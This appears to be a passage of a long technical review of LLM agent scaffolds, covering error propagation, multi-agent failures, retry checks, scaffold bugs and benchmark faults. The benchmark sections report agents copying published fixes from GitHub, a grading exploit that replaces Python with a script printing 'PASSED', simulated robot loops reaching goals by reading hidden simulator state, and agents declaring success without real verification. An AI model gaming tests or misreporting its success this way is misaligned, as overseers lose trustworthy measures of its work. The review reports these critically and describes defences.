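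The gateway was tested with five models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the models averaged 87.7% with their providers' built-in search and 86.1% with the gateway and the search company BrightData. The gateway cut the cost of search by 91%, from $20.00 to $1.80 per thousand questions, excluding the cost of running the model. For all five models, the typical answer took longer than with built-in search.

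The five models also scored almost the same on SimpleQA when they used the shared search. Their scores ranged from 9.7% to 54.9% without search, and from 85.3% to 87.0% with the gateway and BrightData. Looking up a short fact requires little from the model, so this is close to the easiest case for a model-agnostic component.

Built-in search was better for recent events. On FreshQA, whose answers change over time, it averaged 72.6%, compared with 68.0% for the gateway with BrightData. It came first with every model. This may be because the providers have fresher indexes or because they trained their models to work with their own search, but the test can't separate these explanations.

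The gateway did have an advantage when another program had to read the answer. On HotpotQA, the researchers asked for the answer alone. With built-in search, Claude Sonnet 4 began 78.1% of its answers with "Based on the search results". Of the answers that failed an exact match, 62.3% contained the right answer. A person would hardly mind the extra text, but a program that accepts only a name would reject these answers. The models in this study are now old, and later ones may follow such instructions better.

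### How much adaptation is compatible with being model-agnostic?

The strict definition in ExpHarness allows all of these adaptations because they work only through the model's inputs and outputs. A scaffold could contain a different prompt, tool set and retry rule for each of fifty models and still meet the definition. In practice, it would be fifty scaffolds that share some code, and the work done for those models would not help a new one.

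It helps to separate adaptations that depend on which model is running from those that don't. Three that don't are limiting how long shell commands can run, returning a clear error when an argument is missing, and resuming a reply that reached the output limit. These changes help models with a particular weakness and rarely hinder others. Translating between message formats depends on the provider's service, but not on how the model behaves. A prompt written to stop Kimi from sending empty edits does depend on the model, and someone has to recheck it whenever a new version comes out. PA-Tool is a mixed case because its procedure works for any model but its output suits only one.

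A developer could check whether a scaffold is model-agnostic by testing it on a model that played no part in its design. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test, using two models to choose a scaffold for a third. Their method picked OpenCode every time. OpenCode was the best of the four scaffolds for MiniMax and Kimi, and was 2.7 points of fit below the best for Qwen. The test covered only three models and concerned the choice of a scaffold, not its design, but it suggests that a scaffold can serve an unfamiliar model fairly well without special treatment. The results for openJiuwen suggest the same. It used the same prompts and tools for all five models tested and had the highest TUA-Bench score for four of them.

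## How do errors pass from one stage to the next?

A staged pipeline succeeds only if all its stages do, so several fairly reliable stages can make an unreliable whole. Suppose grounding succeeds on 90% of tasks, inference on 80% of the tasks that get past grounding, and execution on 95% of those that get past inference. The overall success rate is:

0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.684

Out of 1,000 tasks, 100 fail at grounding, 180 at inference and 36 at execution. Halving the failure rate at inference would raise the overall success rate by about 9 percentage points, compared with about 4 for grounding and 2 for execution.

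The second and third rates count only tasks where the earlier stages succeeded. A developer can estimate such a rate by giving the inference stage a correct list of objects, as Li and colleagues did in one test of TaskGround. Running inference on the grounding stage's actual output gives a lower figure, which already includes grounding mistakes. Multiplying that figure by 90% would count those mistakes twice.

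The same multiplication applies within a stage. If a task needs *k* objects and grounding finds each one independently with probability *r*, it finds them all with probability *r*ᵏ. With five objects, that is 82% when *r* is 0.96 but 46% when *r* is 0.856. TaskGround's recall of 91.7% with GPT-5 and 80.5% with Qwen3.5-9B would give 65% and 34%.

### Why real errors are not independent

Misses tend to cluster because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose half of all requests name their objects plainly, and grounding finds every one. The other half only hint at their objects, and grounding finds each with probability 0.712. Average recall is still 85.6%, but grounding finds all five objects on 59% of tasks, not the 46% given by *r*ᵏ. The formula is too pessimistic when misses are concentrated in the harder tasks.

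Errors can also cause further errors. Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, labelled the faults in 310 runs of an agent that diagnoses IT outages. Failed runs averaged 2.6 kinds of fault with Gemini-3-Flash, 4.7 with Kimi-K2 and 5.3 with GPT-OSS-120B. After a minor tool error, Kimi-K2 sometimes stopped diagnosing the outage and began debugging its own scripts. GPT-OSS-120B lost earlier parts of the conversation in 24% of runs and could forget which alerts it was investigating.

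These counts don't prove that one fault led to the next, since a difficult outage could produce several faults independently. Successful runs also contain faults, and more than 90% of Kimi-K2's included repeated steps, though repetition can be useful in this work because an engineer may need to check the same reading several times. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) examines only runs that ended in a wrong answer, so it can't show which faults are harmless. A stronger test would insert one error at a known stage and compare the rest of the run with runs that lacked it.

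### Five kinds of hand-off failure

A hand-off is the point where one stage's output becomes the next stage's input. Errors that pass through it differ in how easily a later stage can detect and repair them.

When one stage leaves out an object or fact, later stages may not recover it. If TaskGround's grounder leaves the rag out of its slice of the map, the robot can't wipe the table, because no later stage searches the full map for one. Teams of agents lose facts in the same way. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) describes a supervisor agent that told a phone agent to log in with an email address. The phone agent had opened documentation stating that the username was a phone number. When the login failed, the phone agent reported only that the login details were wrong, so the supervisor never received that information.

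TaskGround's goals for VirtualHome can use only two relations, "on" and "inside". If someone asks for a chair beside the window, the model may understand the request but have no valid way to write it as a goal. Code deletes the invalid goal, so the robot completes the remaining goals and stops without moving the chair.

One of TaskGround's completion rules adds a cleaning step before the robot puts anything on a dirty surface. This makes sense when the robot is putting a cup on a table, but not when it is asked to leave muddy boots on a dirty doormat. In that case, the robot may clean the mat first.

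An output with the wrong meaning can pass to the next stage if its format is valid. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a sequential pipeline produced a confident probability although no later stage had checked whether the evidence from earlier stages had any substance. The number was in the right format, so nothing stopped it. Bad formats are easier to detect, and code can catch them and request a new output. In *MASLab* (2025), they caused 57% of the failures of AgentVerse, a multi-agent system, on mathematics problems with Qwen-2.5-14B.

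**A plan that was correct when the model wrote it can fail if the world then changes.** Suppose the owner carries the dirty cup to the kitchen while the robot fetches a fresh one. The robot then reaches for a cup that isn't there. A loop can have this problem too. In the experiment by Muriki and colleagues, it scored lower with an outdated map.

An agent usually gets an error message when a cup is missing or a login fails, but it gets none in the examples of the chair, the doormat and the confident probability, because every action succeeds. More retries can't fix these failures unless something compares the result with what the person wanted.

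Cemri and colleagues give rough frequencies for faults in seven multi-agent systems, based on more than 200 runs, mostly with GPT-4o and Claude 3 models. They attribute 41.8% of the faults to specifications and system design, 36.9% to misalignment between agents and 21.3% to poor verification. Most of the misalignment faults involve an agent acting against its own reasoning (14.0% of all faults) or failing to ask for clarification (11.7%), which can also happen with a single agent. Withholding information accounts for only 1.7% of all faults, and ignoring another agent's input for 0.2%. A language model assigned many of the labels, and the researchers warn that different causes can look alike in the record of a run.

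Researchers also disagree about whether to focus on improving the model or the scaffold. *TRACE*, which sorts failures into those of planning, monitoring and evaluating outcomes, attributes recurring patterns of failure to weak abilities and calls for training with feedback on each step. Cemri and colleagues put more weight on system design. They improved the role instructions in ChatDev, a simulated software company made of agents, and its success rate rose by 9.4% with the same model and user prompts. This shows that a better scaffold can prevent some failures, but not that it can prevent the rest.

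### Do errors multiply in teams of agents?

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and matched computing budgets. In an independent team, agents work separately and a final step joins their answers without comparing them. In a centralized team, an orchestrator assigns the work and checks the results.

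The study's best-known figures are that errors grow 17.2-fold in independent teams and 4.4-fold in centralized ones. These are estimates, based on the tokens in each run, of the extra work that coordination failures cause. They can't be ratios of failure rates, because single agents already failed 53.4% of the tasks, and even a 4.4-fold increase would exceed 100%. Independent teams failed 63.0% of tasks and centralized teams 53.7%, which is 1.18 and 1.01 times the single-agent rate.

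A theorem in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a better sense of how fast failures can grow. Suppose *n* agents do separate subtasks, each makes an error with probability *p*, the errors are independent, and one surviving error ruins the result. The team then fails with probability:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The team's failure rate is never more than *n* times *p*, where *n* is the number of agents and *p* is each agent's error rate. Four agents with a 10% error rate each fail as a team 34% of the time. If a central checker catches three quarters of the errors and the agents correct them, *p* falls to 2.5% and the team fails 9.6% of the time, about as often as one unchecked agent. The paper cites the 17.2-fold figure alongside this theorem, but the teams in Kim and colleagues' main comparison had at most four agents, so under the theorem their failure rate could grow at most fourfold.

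In the experiment, teams whose members or orchestrator checked the work made 22.7% fewer factual errors than single agents, while teams whose agents worked independently made 4.6% more. But centralized teams took almost four times as many turns as single agents and solved about the same share of tasks (46.3% versus 46.6%).

Results varied widely around the average, depending on the task. On financial analysis, centralized teams raised success from 34.9% to 63.1%, because one agent could read regulatory news while another read company filings. On PlanCraft, which involves crafting items in Minecraft, success fell from 56.8% to 28.2%. A single agent could make a wall by looking up the recipe, moving the stone and crafting the item. A team divided the recipe, the inventory and the crafting among different agents, even though all of them could already see the inventory.

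Passed-on errors may explain only part of the PlanCraft result. With a fixed token budget, messages between agents also leave fewer tokens for the task. In the statistical model that Kim and colleagues fitted to all their results, the measure of error growth had no significant independent effect on success. The experiment is better evidence that unnecessary hand-offs hurt performance than that errors grow as they pass between agents.

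### What a check repairs and what it spoils

A scaffold can send a faulty result back for another attempt, but the check that triggers the retry makes mistakes too. Let *s* be the success rate without the check. The check detects a share *d* of wrong results, and the retry fixes a share *c* of those. It also rejects a share *a* of right results, and the retry spoils a share *h* of those. As in the earlier formula for a scaffold's gain, the new success rate adds the failures fixed and subtracts the successes spoiled:

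*s* + (1 − *s*) × *d* × *c* − *s* × *a* × *h*

The table applies this to the three-stage pipeline and to a more reliable one. In every row, half of the retries after a detected error succeed (*c* = 0.5), and half of those after a false alarm do damage (*h* = 0.5).

| Success without check | Errors detected (*d*) | False alarms (*a*) | Success with check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68.4% | 80% | 5% | 79.3% |
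| 68.4% | 30% | 20% | 66.3% |
| 95.0% | 80% | 5% | 94.6% |

A good check raises the weaker pipeline's success rate by 11 percentage points, and a poor one lowers it by 2. The good check slightly harms the pipeline that already succeeds 95% of the time, because at these rates it helps only when the pipeline's success rate *s* is below 94%.

The retry also needs access to whatever caused the failure. If the rag is missing from the slice, running inference again on the same slice can't fix the error, even with a perfect detector, so *c* is zero. The scaffold has to return to grounding and the full map.

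The value of *d* depends on what the check examines. A chess program written by ChatDev accepted illegal moves but passed every review, because the reviewers checked things like whether the code compiled. When Cemri and colleagues added a review of the high-level goals, success on a set of programming tasks rose by 15.6 points. In the study of IT outages, Gemini-3-Flash declared success after poor verification much more often in its failed runs than in its successful ones. Sebin and colleagues recommend requiring outside evidence, such as a cleared alert, before the agent can stop.

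A second model call may repeat the first call's mistake. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, argues that larger models in a group agree almost completely and rarely correct one another, while smaller ones remain more independent. If that holds for a pipeline's checks, *d* will be lowest for the errors the model rates as most plausible. A check based on a test result or a sensor reading doesn't carry over the model's misunderstanding, though it can have faults of its own.

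### Loops that observe the result

Unlike an open pipeline, a loop sends results back to earlier stages, which gives the model a chance to recover from errors. Starace measured recovery in the GAIA study as the share of attempts that ended with a correct answer despite at least one tool error. At Level 2, the average over five models was 38% for ReAct, 57% for planner-actor-rater and 51% for planner-then-executor. The pattern didn't appear at Level 1, where some combinations of model and scaffold had no tool errors.

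Starace suggests that the rater may catch errors and that a written plan may survive a failed step, but the study didn't test either explanation. A simpler explanation is that these two scaffolds answered more questions correctly in general. Their average Level 2 accuracy, excluding the attempts spoiled by the software defect, was 72% and 69%, compared with 57% for ReAct. Those gaps of 15 and 12 points are close to the recovery gaps of 19 and 13. ReAct also had different tools and made 22 tool calls per attempt, compared with 9 and 6 for the other two, so it had more chances to encounter an error.

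The recovery figures suggest at most that a loop may recover better when it has a plan or a reviewer. They are not evidence for open pipelines, because both planning scaffolds let the model use tools and see the results while it carried out the plan.

Ren, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agentic World Models via Knowledgeable Experience Learning*, built a loop that looks for errors by comparing predictions with outcomes. Their system, WorldMind, works in simulated homes and leaves the model's weights unchanged:

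1. The model chooses an action and writes down what it expects to happen.
2. The simulator carries out the action, and the model summarises the new state.
3. Another model call judges whether the prediction contradicts the outcome.
4. If it does, a further call writes a rule, which the scaffold can add to the prompt in later tasks.

For example, the model may predict that it can put an object down while it is still far from the destination. The simulator rejects the action, and WorldMind adds a rule to go to the destination first. A programmer wrote this step into TaskGround's executor in advance, whereas WorldMind has to fail at least once to learn it.

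With GPT-4.1-mini, WorldMind solved 49.2% of tasks on EB-ALFRED and 50.8% on EB-Habitat, two household benchmarks. ReAct solved 41.2% and 41.6%. SimuRA, which simulates outcomes but keeps no rules between tasks, solved 45.6% and 48.4%. WorldMind's lead over SimuRA is small enough that it could be due to chance. WorldMind also built its summaries from the simulator's true state, an advantage a real robot would lack.

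Saved lessons can carry errors from one task to the next. On EB-ALFRED, three other systems that kept a shared memory scored between 37.2% and 41.2% with the same model, no better than ReAct, though all three beat ReAct on EB-Habitat. Comparing predictions with outcomes also can't reveal a misread request, because a model that wrongly thinks someone wants tea can still correctly predict that the kettle will boil.

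Another approach is to look for mistakes before acting. *SPIRAL*, by Zhang, Ganapavarapu and colleagues, has one model propose steps, predict their results and criticise them, while a search algorithm returns to the more promising branches. On multi-step tasks from a benchmark of everyday online services, this raised Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy from 50.2% with its best linear plan to 79.5%. ReAct reached only 51.4%, so in this test being able to try another branch seems to have mattered more than step-by-step feedback. Llama 3.3 70B, which already scored 94.8%, gained 4 percentage points.

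### A coding agent that controls a robot

A general coding loop can repair many robot errors if it gets enough attempts and accurate feedback. *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (Tsui, Fang and Hwu, 2026) describes FAEA, a system that controls simulated robot arms. FAEA runs the unmodified loop from the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's kit for building agents, with Claude Opus 4.5. The model writes a Python script for the arm, runs it in the simulator, reads the result and revises the script.

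In one task, the arm had to put a bowl on a cabinet but kept failing to lift the bowl. The model compared positions before and after the approach and found that the gripper was pushing the bowl away. It then changed the script so that the gripper came straight down, and succeeded on the fifth attempt. An open pipeline would have stopped after executing the first script.

FAEA succeeded on 84.9% of 120 tasks in LIBERO, 85.7% of 70 trials in ManiSkill3 and 96% of 50 tasks in MetaWorld. In a pilot with at most ten attempts per LIBERO task, it succeeded on 70.6%. The researchers then removed the limit and reran the 35 failed tasks, and FAEA solved 17 of them.

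Those rates depend on information that a robot in a home wouldn't have. The simulator supplied exact object positions and a reliable signal of success, so in the formula *d* was close to 1 and *a* close to 0. The loop could also reset the scene after each failure, and the hardest group of ManiSkill tasks took 25.6 attempts on average. This setup resembles the early self-correction experiments in which the scaffold used the right answers to decide when to stop.

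Tsui and colleagues point out that, on hardware, a camera that consistently places a cup two centimetres too far left may cause the model to repeat the same wrong correction in script after script. An outdated position could make it try to fix a problem that no longer exists. They recommend recording the time and uncertainty of each observation and rejecting those that are too old or unreliable. Even with perfect positions, FAEA never inserted a peg into a hole, because the task requires finer control than its scripts could provide.

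The experiment also tested general rules outside the setting they came from. Human tips on handling the gripper raised success on LIBERO to 88.2%. With the same tips on ManiSkill, successes fell from 60 to 57 out of 70, and the cost rose by 47%. The three-trial difference could easily be chance, but successes at plugging in a charger fell from three out of five to none.

### When a fixed pipeline is safer

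Trial and error is a poor method when a failed attempt does lasting harm. A simulator can reset and a programmer can restore a file, but a payment or a sent email is hard to undo. TaskGround produces its whole list of actions before the robot moves, so code or a person can inspect the list first. In a loop, the agent chooses each action after the previous one has run, so a scaffold can only approve actions one at a time.

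Loops also explore more, including in unintended ways. In two MetaWorld tasks, FAEA reached the goal by reading the simulator's internal state or exhaustively trying final positions. Tsui and colleagues counted both as failures and warn that such persistence could be dangerous around people or fragile objects. The loop that Muriki and colleagues tested also attempted impossible actions far more often than the planner with fixed stages.

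A fixed pipeline is safer than an agent loop when the steps are known, the world changes little while they run, and mistakes are hard to undo. It also suits work that has no reliable check, since a faulty check can spoil good results. It records the output of each stage, which makes errors easier to trace. But it is safe only if it stops when something unexpected happens, because a pipeline that continues without checking that each action worked can do as much damage as a badly designed loop.

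Code can also control a loop without dictating every step in advance. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which covers diagnosing faults in IT systems, the model reasons about causes, and code handles records, stopping and verification. The paper claims that this eliminates the kinds of agent error that made up 67.7% of those it observed. A run with several errors can still fail from the ones that remain, so 67.7% is not the share of failed runs that would succeed.

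With a modest change, the household robot's scaffold could check after each action that the world matches the executor's record. If the cup is missing, the scaffold could update the map and run grounding again, up to a fixed number of times, and ask the owner if those attempts fail. Actions that can't be undone could still require approval before the robot starts. Checking and retrying would fix some errors caused by lost objects and stale plans, but the robot still couldn't move the chair until someone added "beside" to the vocabulary.

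## When is a failure the fault of the scaffold's own software?

Like any program, a scaffold has bugs. Someone using an agent usually sees only that the task failed, not whether the model chose badly or the code lost a good answer. One way to find out is to change the code while keeping the model and task fixed. If the failure goes away over enough attempts to rule out chance, the scaffold was at fault.

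Some failures involve both the model and the scaffold. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, read 3,037 bug reports from four open-source projects, including Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. They found 255 bugs that appeared only when the model gave a particular kind of reply and the scaffold handled it badly. In one of these, Codex replaced a long conversation with a summary that left out the files the model had already edited. The model then wrote a new plan and waited for the user, as if it had just started. A better summary would have prevented this, and a model that checked the files first might have avoided it too. Users often asked for safeguards in the scaffold, while developers sometimes blamed the model.

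In 108 of the 255 cases, the agent gave a wrong result without any error or warning. Only 71 were crashes. The share of crashes was even smaller in *Where Agent Frameworks Fall Short* (2026), at 5.5% of the sampled agent-framework bugs, compared with 51.4% for deep-learning frameworks. A developer who tests only for crashes will miss most of these bugs, and the silent ones are the easiest to mistake for a limit of the model.

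### An error code missing from a list

The error code behind the spoiled attempts in the GAIA study meant that a Claude model had requested a web page whose address was no longer in the conversation. Anthropic's programming library didn't have the code in its list of errors, so it treated the reply as invalid. The evaluation software then sent the damaged record back with its next request, and Anthropic's service rejected the whole request. This ended the attempt, although a model can often work around a page that won't load.

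Starace added the code to the library's list and repeated four of the failed attempts, and the library accepted the code in all four. But 242 of the 314 spoiled attempts came from the third round of runs, which already had this fix. The library no longer failed, but the agent loop still ended the run when it received the error.

Leaving out the spoiled attempts widens Claude Opus 4.7's gap between scaffolds from 14 points to 28 at Level 2, but narrows it from 13 points to 3 at Level 1. The defect lowered the scores of only the two planning scaffolds. At Level 2 ReAct scored lowest, so the defect brought the other two closer to it. At Level 1 all three were about equal without the spoiled attempts, so the defect made ReAct look better than the others. None of the spoiled attempts had a clean rerun, so the size of both gaps is uncertain.

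### Good work that the grader couldn't use

An adapter is the code that connects a scaffold to a benchmark. It gives the agent the task and collects the result. Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-SWE-Bench*, compared a bare adapter with a full one for OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold, using the model GLM 5.1 on 350 software repairs. Over three runs, the average success rate was 19.3% with the bare adapter and 71.2% with the full one. (The figures that Liu and Han quote differ slightly, apparently because they come from an earlier version of the paper.)

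With the bare adapter, the grader couldn't apply the patch to the project in 69.1% of tasks. Among the patches it could apply, about 63% solved the task, compared with about 72% for the full adapter. This comparison is rough because the usable patches may have come from easier tasks, but it suggests that most of the 52-point gap was unrelated to how well the agent repaired software. The full adapter copies the changes directly from the project's files, so the wording and format of the agent's final message don't matter.

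Dan and colleagues found a much smaller fault of this kind in SWE-Bench Pro V2. Pi and OpenCode gave the agent one copy of Node, a program that runs JavaScript, while the grader used another. In 13 trials, an agent rebuilt part of a project with its copy, and the grader crashed on the result. Kimi K3 lost five trials this way in Pi and two in OpenCode, GLM-5.3 lost two in each, and Inkling lost two in OpenCode.

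Thirteen trials are 0.3% of those run in the two scaffolds. But Kimi K3 failed only about 26 of 642 tasks in Pi, so this fault accounts for about a fifth of its failures there. Without it, OpenCode's 1.7-point lead over Pi with that model might have been about half a point smaller. Even a fault too rare to notice at a 50% success rate can distort a comparison between systems that solve nearly every task.

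### Replies cut off at the output limit

OpenCode's 8- to 9-point deficit with Qwen3.8-27B is harder to explain. OpenCode limited each reply to 32,000 tokens, and the model sometimes reached that limit while still reasoning. On the large set of SWE-bench Verified tasks, 34 OpenCode trials ended this way and 33 of them failed. In 32 of the trials, the agent hadn't changed any files. Claude Code had cut-off replies in 52 trials, but it almost always asked the model to continue, and 69% of those trials succeeded. mini-SWE-agent never reached its limit.

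Liu and Han tested whether the missing request to continue caused the whole deficit, and found no clear benefit from adding it. They took 41 tasks that OpenCode had failed after a cut-off reply or without changing any files, and ran each one twice with the original software and twice with Claude Code's request added. The success rate was 58.5% without the request and 63.4% with it, a difference that could easily be chance. More than half of the failed tasks succeeded when simply run again, because the model's replies often stayed within the limit the next time.

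Raising the limit to 131,000 tokens seemed to help more. On 73 affected tasks, with two runs each, successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, though the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.076). Liu and Han also checked whether OpenCode had run out of time, since its time limit on the hard set was shorter than Claude Code's. With equal limits, the number of trials that ran out of time fell from 12 to zero, but successes rose only from 31 to 32 out of 89.

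OpenCode trails Claude Code by 7.9 points and mini-SWE-agent by 9.2. Excluding every task where either scaffold in the comparison hit a limit or lost a trial reduces those gaps to 3.4 and 4.6 points. Cut-off replies therefore probably explain about half of the deficit, and the cause of the rest is unknown.

### Four defects that 625 tests missed

Mingbird, the scaffold for small models, came with 625 automated tests, and the software passed them. Wang and Huang then checked its 49 settings and switches by hand. For each one they asked whether it changed what the program did, whether a test used it the way a real user would, whether its effect matched the documentation, and whether a switch that was supposed to turn something off left part of it on. They found four defects:

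| Defect | Why the tests missed it |
|---|---|
| The program ignored a setting in the user's settings file that was supposed to turn on parallel work. | The tests passed the setting straight to the program and skipped the code that reads the file. |
| A switch for turning off repetition detection turned off only one of its rules. | The test checked that this rule was off, but not whether the others were still on. |
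| The documentation promised an exact check on the size of the fixed prompt, but the software compared estimated token counts. | The test checked the estimate, which rose from 849 to 1,250 after a change in the estimating method, with no change to the prompt. |
| The program set a limit on reading files in bytes but counted characters against it. | The test files used plain English characters, which take one byte each. |

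The last defect made the limit about three times too high for Chinese text, because most Chinese characters take three bytes. In all four cases, the individual functions worked as written, so more tests of them would not have found the defects. The fault was in the connection between a setting and the code it was supposed to control, or between a claim and the test meant to support it.

The faulty switch is the most serious defect for research. An experimenter who used it to measure the value of repetition detection would have compared Mingbird with a version that lacked only one rule. A result of "no difference" would be weak evidence about repetition detection as a whole. Wang and Huang repaired the switch before testing repetition detection themselves. Their main comparison with other scaffolds used an older version of Mingbird, which had none of the four defects.

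Wang and Huang fixed the settings file and the reading limit, and added a test for each. They corrected only the documentation for the prompt check, so the software still compares estimates. One person carried out the audit, which can't show how many other defects remain.

### Thirty-five releases of one scaffold

Scaffolds also change often, and every release can introduce faults. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) counted about 10 releases a week for Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding scaffold, and 18 for OpenCode. Many of these products update automatically. When an agent gets worse, users tend to blame the model, even if only the scaffold has changed.

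To isolate the scaffold's effect, the researchers ran 35 successive releases of Qwen Code with one fixed model, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B. Each release attempted 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified twice, for 3,500 runs in all. The researchers left out one other release because a bug had removed most of the model's tools.

The average success rate was 30.5%, with no significant trend from older to newer releases (p = 0.231). Token use rose significantly, from about 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest ones. This is an increase of about 70%, though the paper calls it nearly double. The initial prompt grew by about 8%, and the later releases used about 18% more turns. Because the scaffold resends the history every turn, those two changes would add roughly 30% to 40% to the total, so longer tool outputs or other changes probably account for the rest.

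In one case, the researchers could trace a jump in token use to particular changes. Version 0.1.5 came out a day after version 0.1.4 and solved the same 26% of tasks, but it used 52% more tokens. Its developers had rewritten the search tools and changed how the scaffold showed tool results to the model. Both changes passed all the project's automated tests, which checked whether the code worked but not how many tokens an agent used.

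The study is less convincing about changes in success from one release to the next. Scores ranged from 23% to 39%, but much of that 16-point range may be noise. The two runs of a release disagreed on 12.3% of tasks, and at that rate 35 equally good releases would typically spread over about 10 points by chance. Ben Sghaier and colleagues attribute the swings to the software because the first and second runs had similar averages overall, but similar averages don't show that any single release's score is precise.

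The researchers also stopped every attempt after ten minutes, which may have penalised later releases that took more turns. Users who allow more time might benefit from those releases. The study used one scaffold and one fairly old model, but it shows that months of development can raise costs a great deal without a visible gain on a standard benchmark.

### Faults that make a model look better

Software around a model can also raise its score unfairly. SWE-bench tasks come from real bugs whose fixes are public, so an agent with web access can look up the answer. In the early runs by Liu and Han, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix in 71% of trials, while Claude models did so in less than 1%. Liu and Han identified these trials by searching the agents' tool calls for visits to the fix. The DeepSeek and Qwen trials that fetched the fix succeeded 96% of the time, compared with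 71% for those that never used the network.

That 25-point difference doesn't measure the effect of cheating exactly, because the tasks in the two groups may differ in difficulty. Dan and colleagues made a better comparison by blocking GitHub for one leading model, which had copied solutions from the site on 351 tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. Looking up a published fix is sensible for a programmer at work, and is a problem only in a test, where the score is supposed to measure whether the agent can repair bugs that nobody has fixed yet.

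Answers can also leak without the web. Zheng and colleagues found that some tasks included the project's later history, which contained the fix, and they removed that history. Dan and colleagues showed that when the grader runs on the agent's own machine, a script can get full marks without repairing anything, by replacing the Python program with one that prints "PASSED". They now apply each patch to a clean copy of the project and grade it there.

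Blocking network access can break a scaffold's tools. OpenCode downloads its search program the first time it needs it, so its search tools failed when Liu and Han blocked the network. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, OpenCode solved 6 of the 45 hard tasks without the search program and 11 with it. Part of that difference may be chance, because the effect was small and inconsistent on the larger task set. Liu and Han installed the program in advance for their main results.

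### How to tell a software fault from a weak model

The most useful thing to record is how each attempt ended. Starace's account with Anthropic ran out of credit twice, and the service rejected 1,446 requests. These were easy to find and remove because the logs showed they had used no tokens. Wang and Huang found that one scaffold's software had recorded eight lost connections as completed runs. In a table of scores, all eight would look like model failures. A log should also mark replies that reached the output limit, patches that the grader couldn't apply, and runs that ended with no files changed.

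Rerunning a task shows whether it fails consistently or by chance. Some OpenCode tasks, for example, succeeded on a second attempt. Reruns can't show that the software is sound, because a software fault that affects every run causes failures as consistent as those caused by a real limit of the model. The bare adapter's average of 19.3% came from three runs.

Developers also need to keep the same version of everything they aren't testing, including the model. During Liu and Han's study, DeepSeek replaced DeepSeek-V4-Flash with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash under the same name. With OpenCode, the old model solved 19 of the 45 hard tasks, and the new one solved 27 in each of two runs. Someone who updated OpenCode during that time without knowing about the model switch could easily have credited the OpenCode update with the improvement.

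Once the versions are fixed, a developer can change one part at a time, as Liu and Han did with OpenCode's time and output limits. The developer should rerun the original software alongside the changed version on the same tasks. Otherwise, almost any change will seem to help on tasks chosen because the agent failed them. The developer should also confirm in the logs that only the intended part was off, because testing the switch is not enough. Mingbird's switch for repetition detection had passed its own test.

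## Can a scaffold replace training the model?

A scaffold can replace training when the model already has the skill a task needs and lacks only information, tools or a sensible procedure. If the skill is missing, training usually adds much more. Few experiments compare scaffolding and training on the same model, and one of the best-known comparisons is between a very large scaffolded model and much smaller trained ones.

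### Lessons in place of weight updates

Cai, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization*, describe a scaffold that copies the steps of a training method but leaves the weights alone. The original method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes its successful behaviour more likely. For each problem, GRPO collects a group of answers, gives each one a reward *r*, and calculates how it compares with the rest of the group:

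advantage = (*r* − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and two of five answers are right. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.49, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.22 and each wrong one −0.82. Training then adjusts the weights to make the text of the right answers more probable and the text of the wrong ones less probable. If all five answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the problem has no effect on training.

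Training-Free GRPO keeps the groups and the rewards but turns the comparison into written advice:

1. The model attempts each problem five times, with the lessons learned so far in its prompt.
2. The scaffold scores the attempts and sets aside problems where all five had the same result.
3. The model summarises each attempt, compares the summaries, and writes a short lesson about why some attempts succeeded and others failed.
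4. The model checks the new lessons against the existing store and adds, deletes or rewrites entries.
5. The next round begins with the updated store.

The main experiment consisted of 1,500 attempts at 100 mathematics problems over three rounds. It took under six hours and cost about $18. The finished store then went into the prompt for every new problem.

The researchers tested DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, a 671-billion-parameter model, on AIME, an American school mathematics competition. In a ReAct loop with a tool for running code, the lessons raised its accuracy from 80.0% to 82.7% on the 2024 problems and from 67.9% to 73.3% on the 2025 ones. These scores are averages over 32 runs, but the gains amount to only about 0.8 and 1.6 more problems solved out of each year's 30. On WebWalkerQA, a test of questions about website contents, a separate store of lessons built from 100 queries raised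 accuracy from 63.2% to 67.8%.

The lessons had to come from scored attempts. The model's AIME scores fell slightly when it wrote the same number of tips without attempting any problems. They rose by only about 1 point on each year's exam when it compared its own attempts without seeing the right answers.

### An $18 method against a $10,000 one

Cai and colleagues present their method as a cheaper alternative to reinforcement learning and compare it with ReTool and AFM, two projects that trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table shows AIME accuracy in per cent before and after learning. Every result was obtained with a code tool.

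| Model | What changed | Learning cost | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus (671B) | Prompt | $18 | 80.0 → 82.7 | 67.9 → 73.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Prompt | $3 | 13.5 → 14.9 | 9.6 → 11.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | Prompt | $4 | 29.1 → 33.5 | 19.5 → 25.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (ReTool) | Weights | $10,000 | 29.6 → 67.0 | 23.1 → 49.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (AFM) | Weights | $10,000 | 29.6 → 66.7 | 23.1 → 59.8 |

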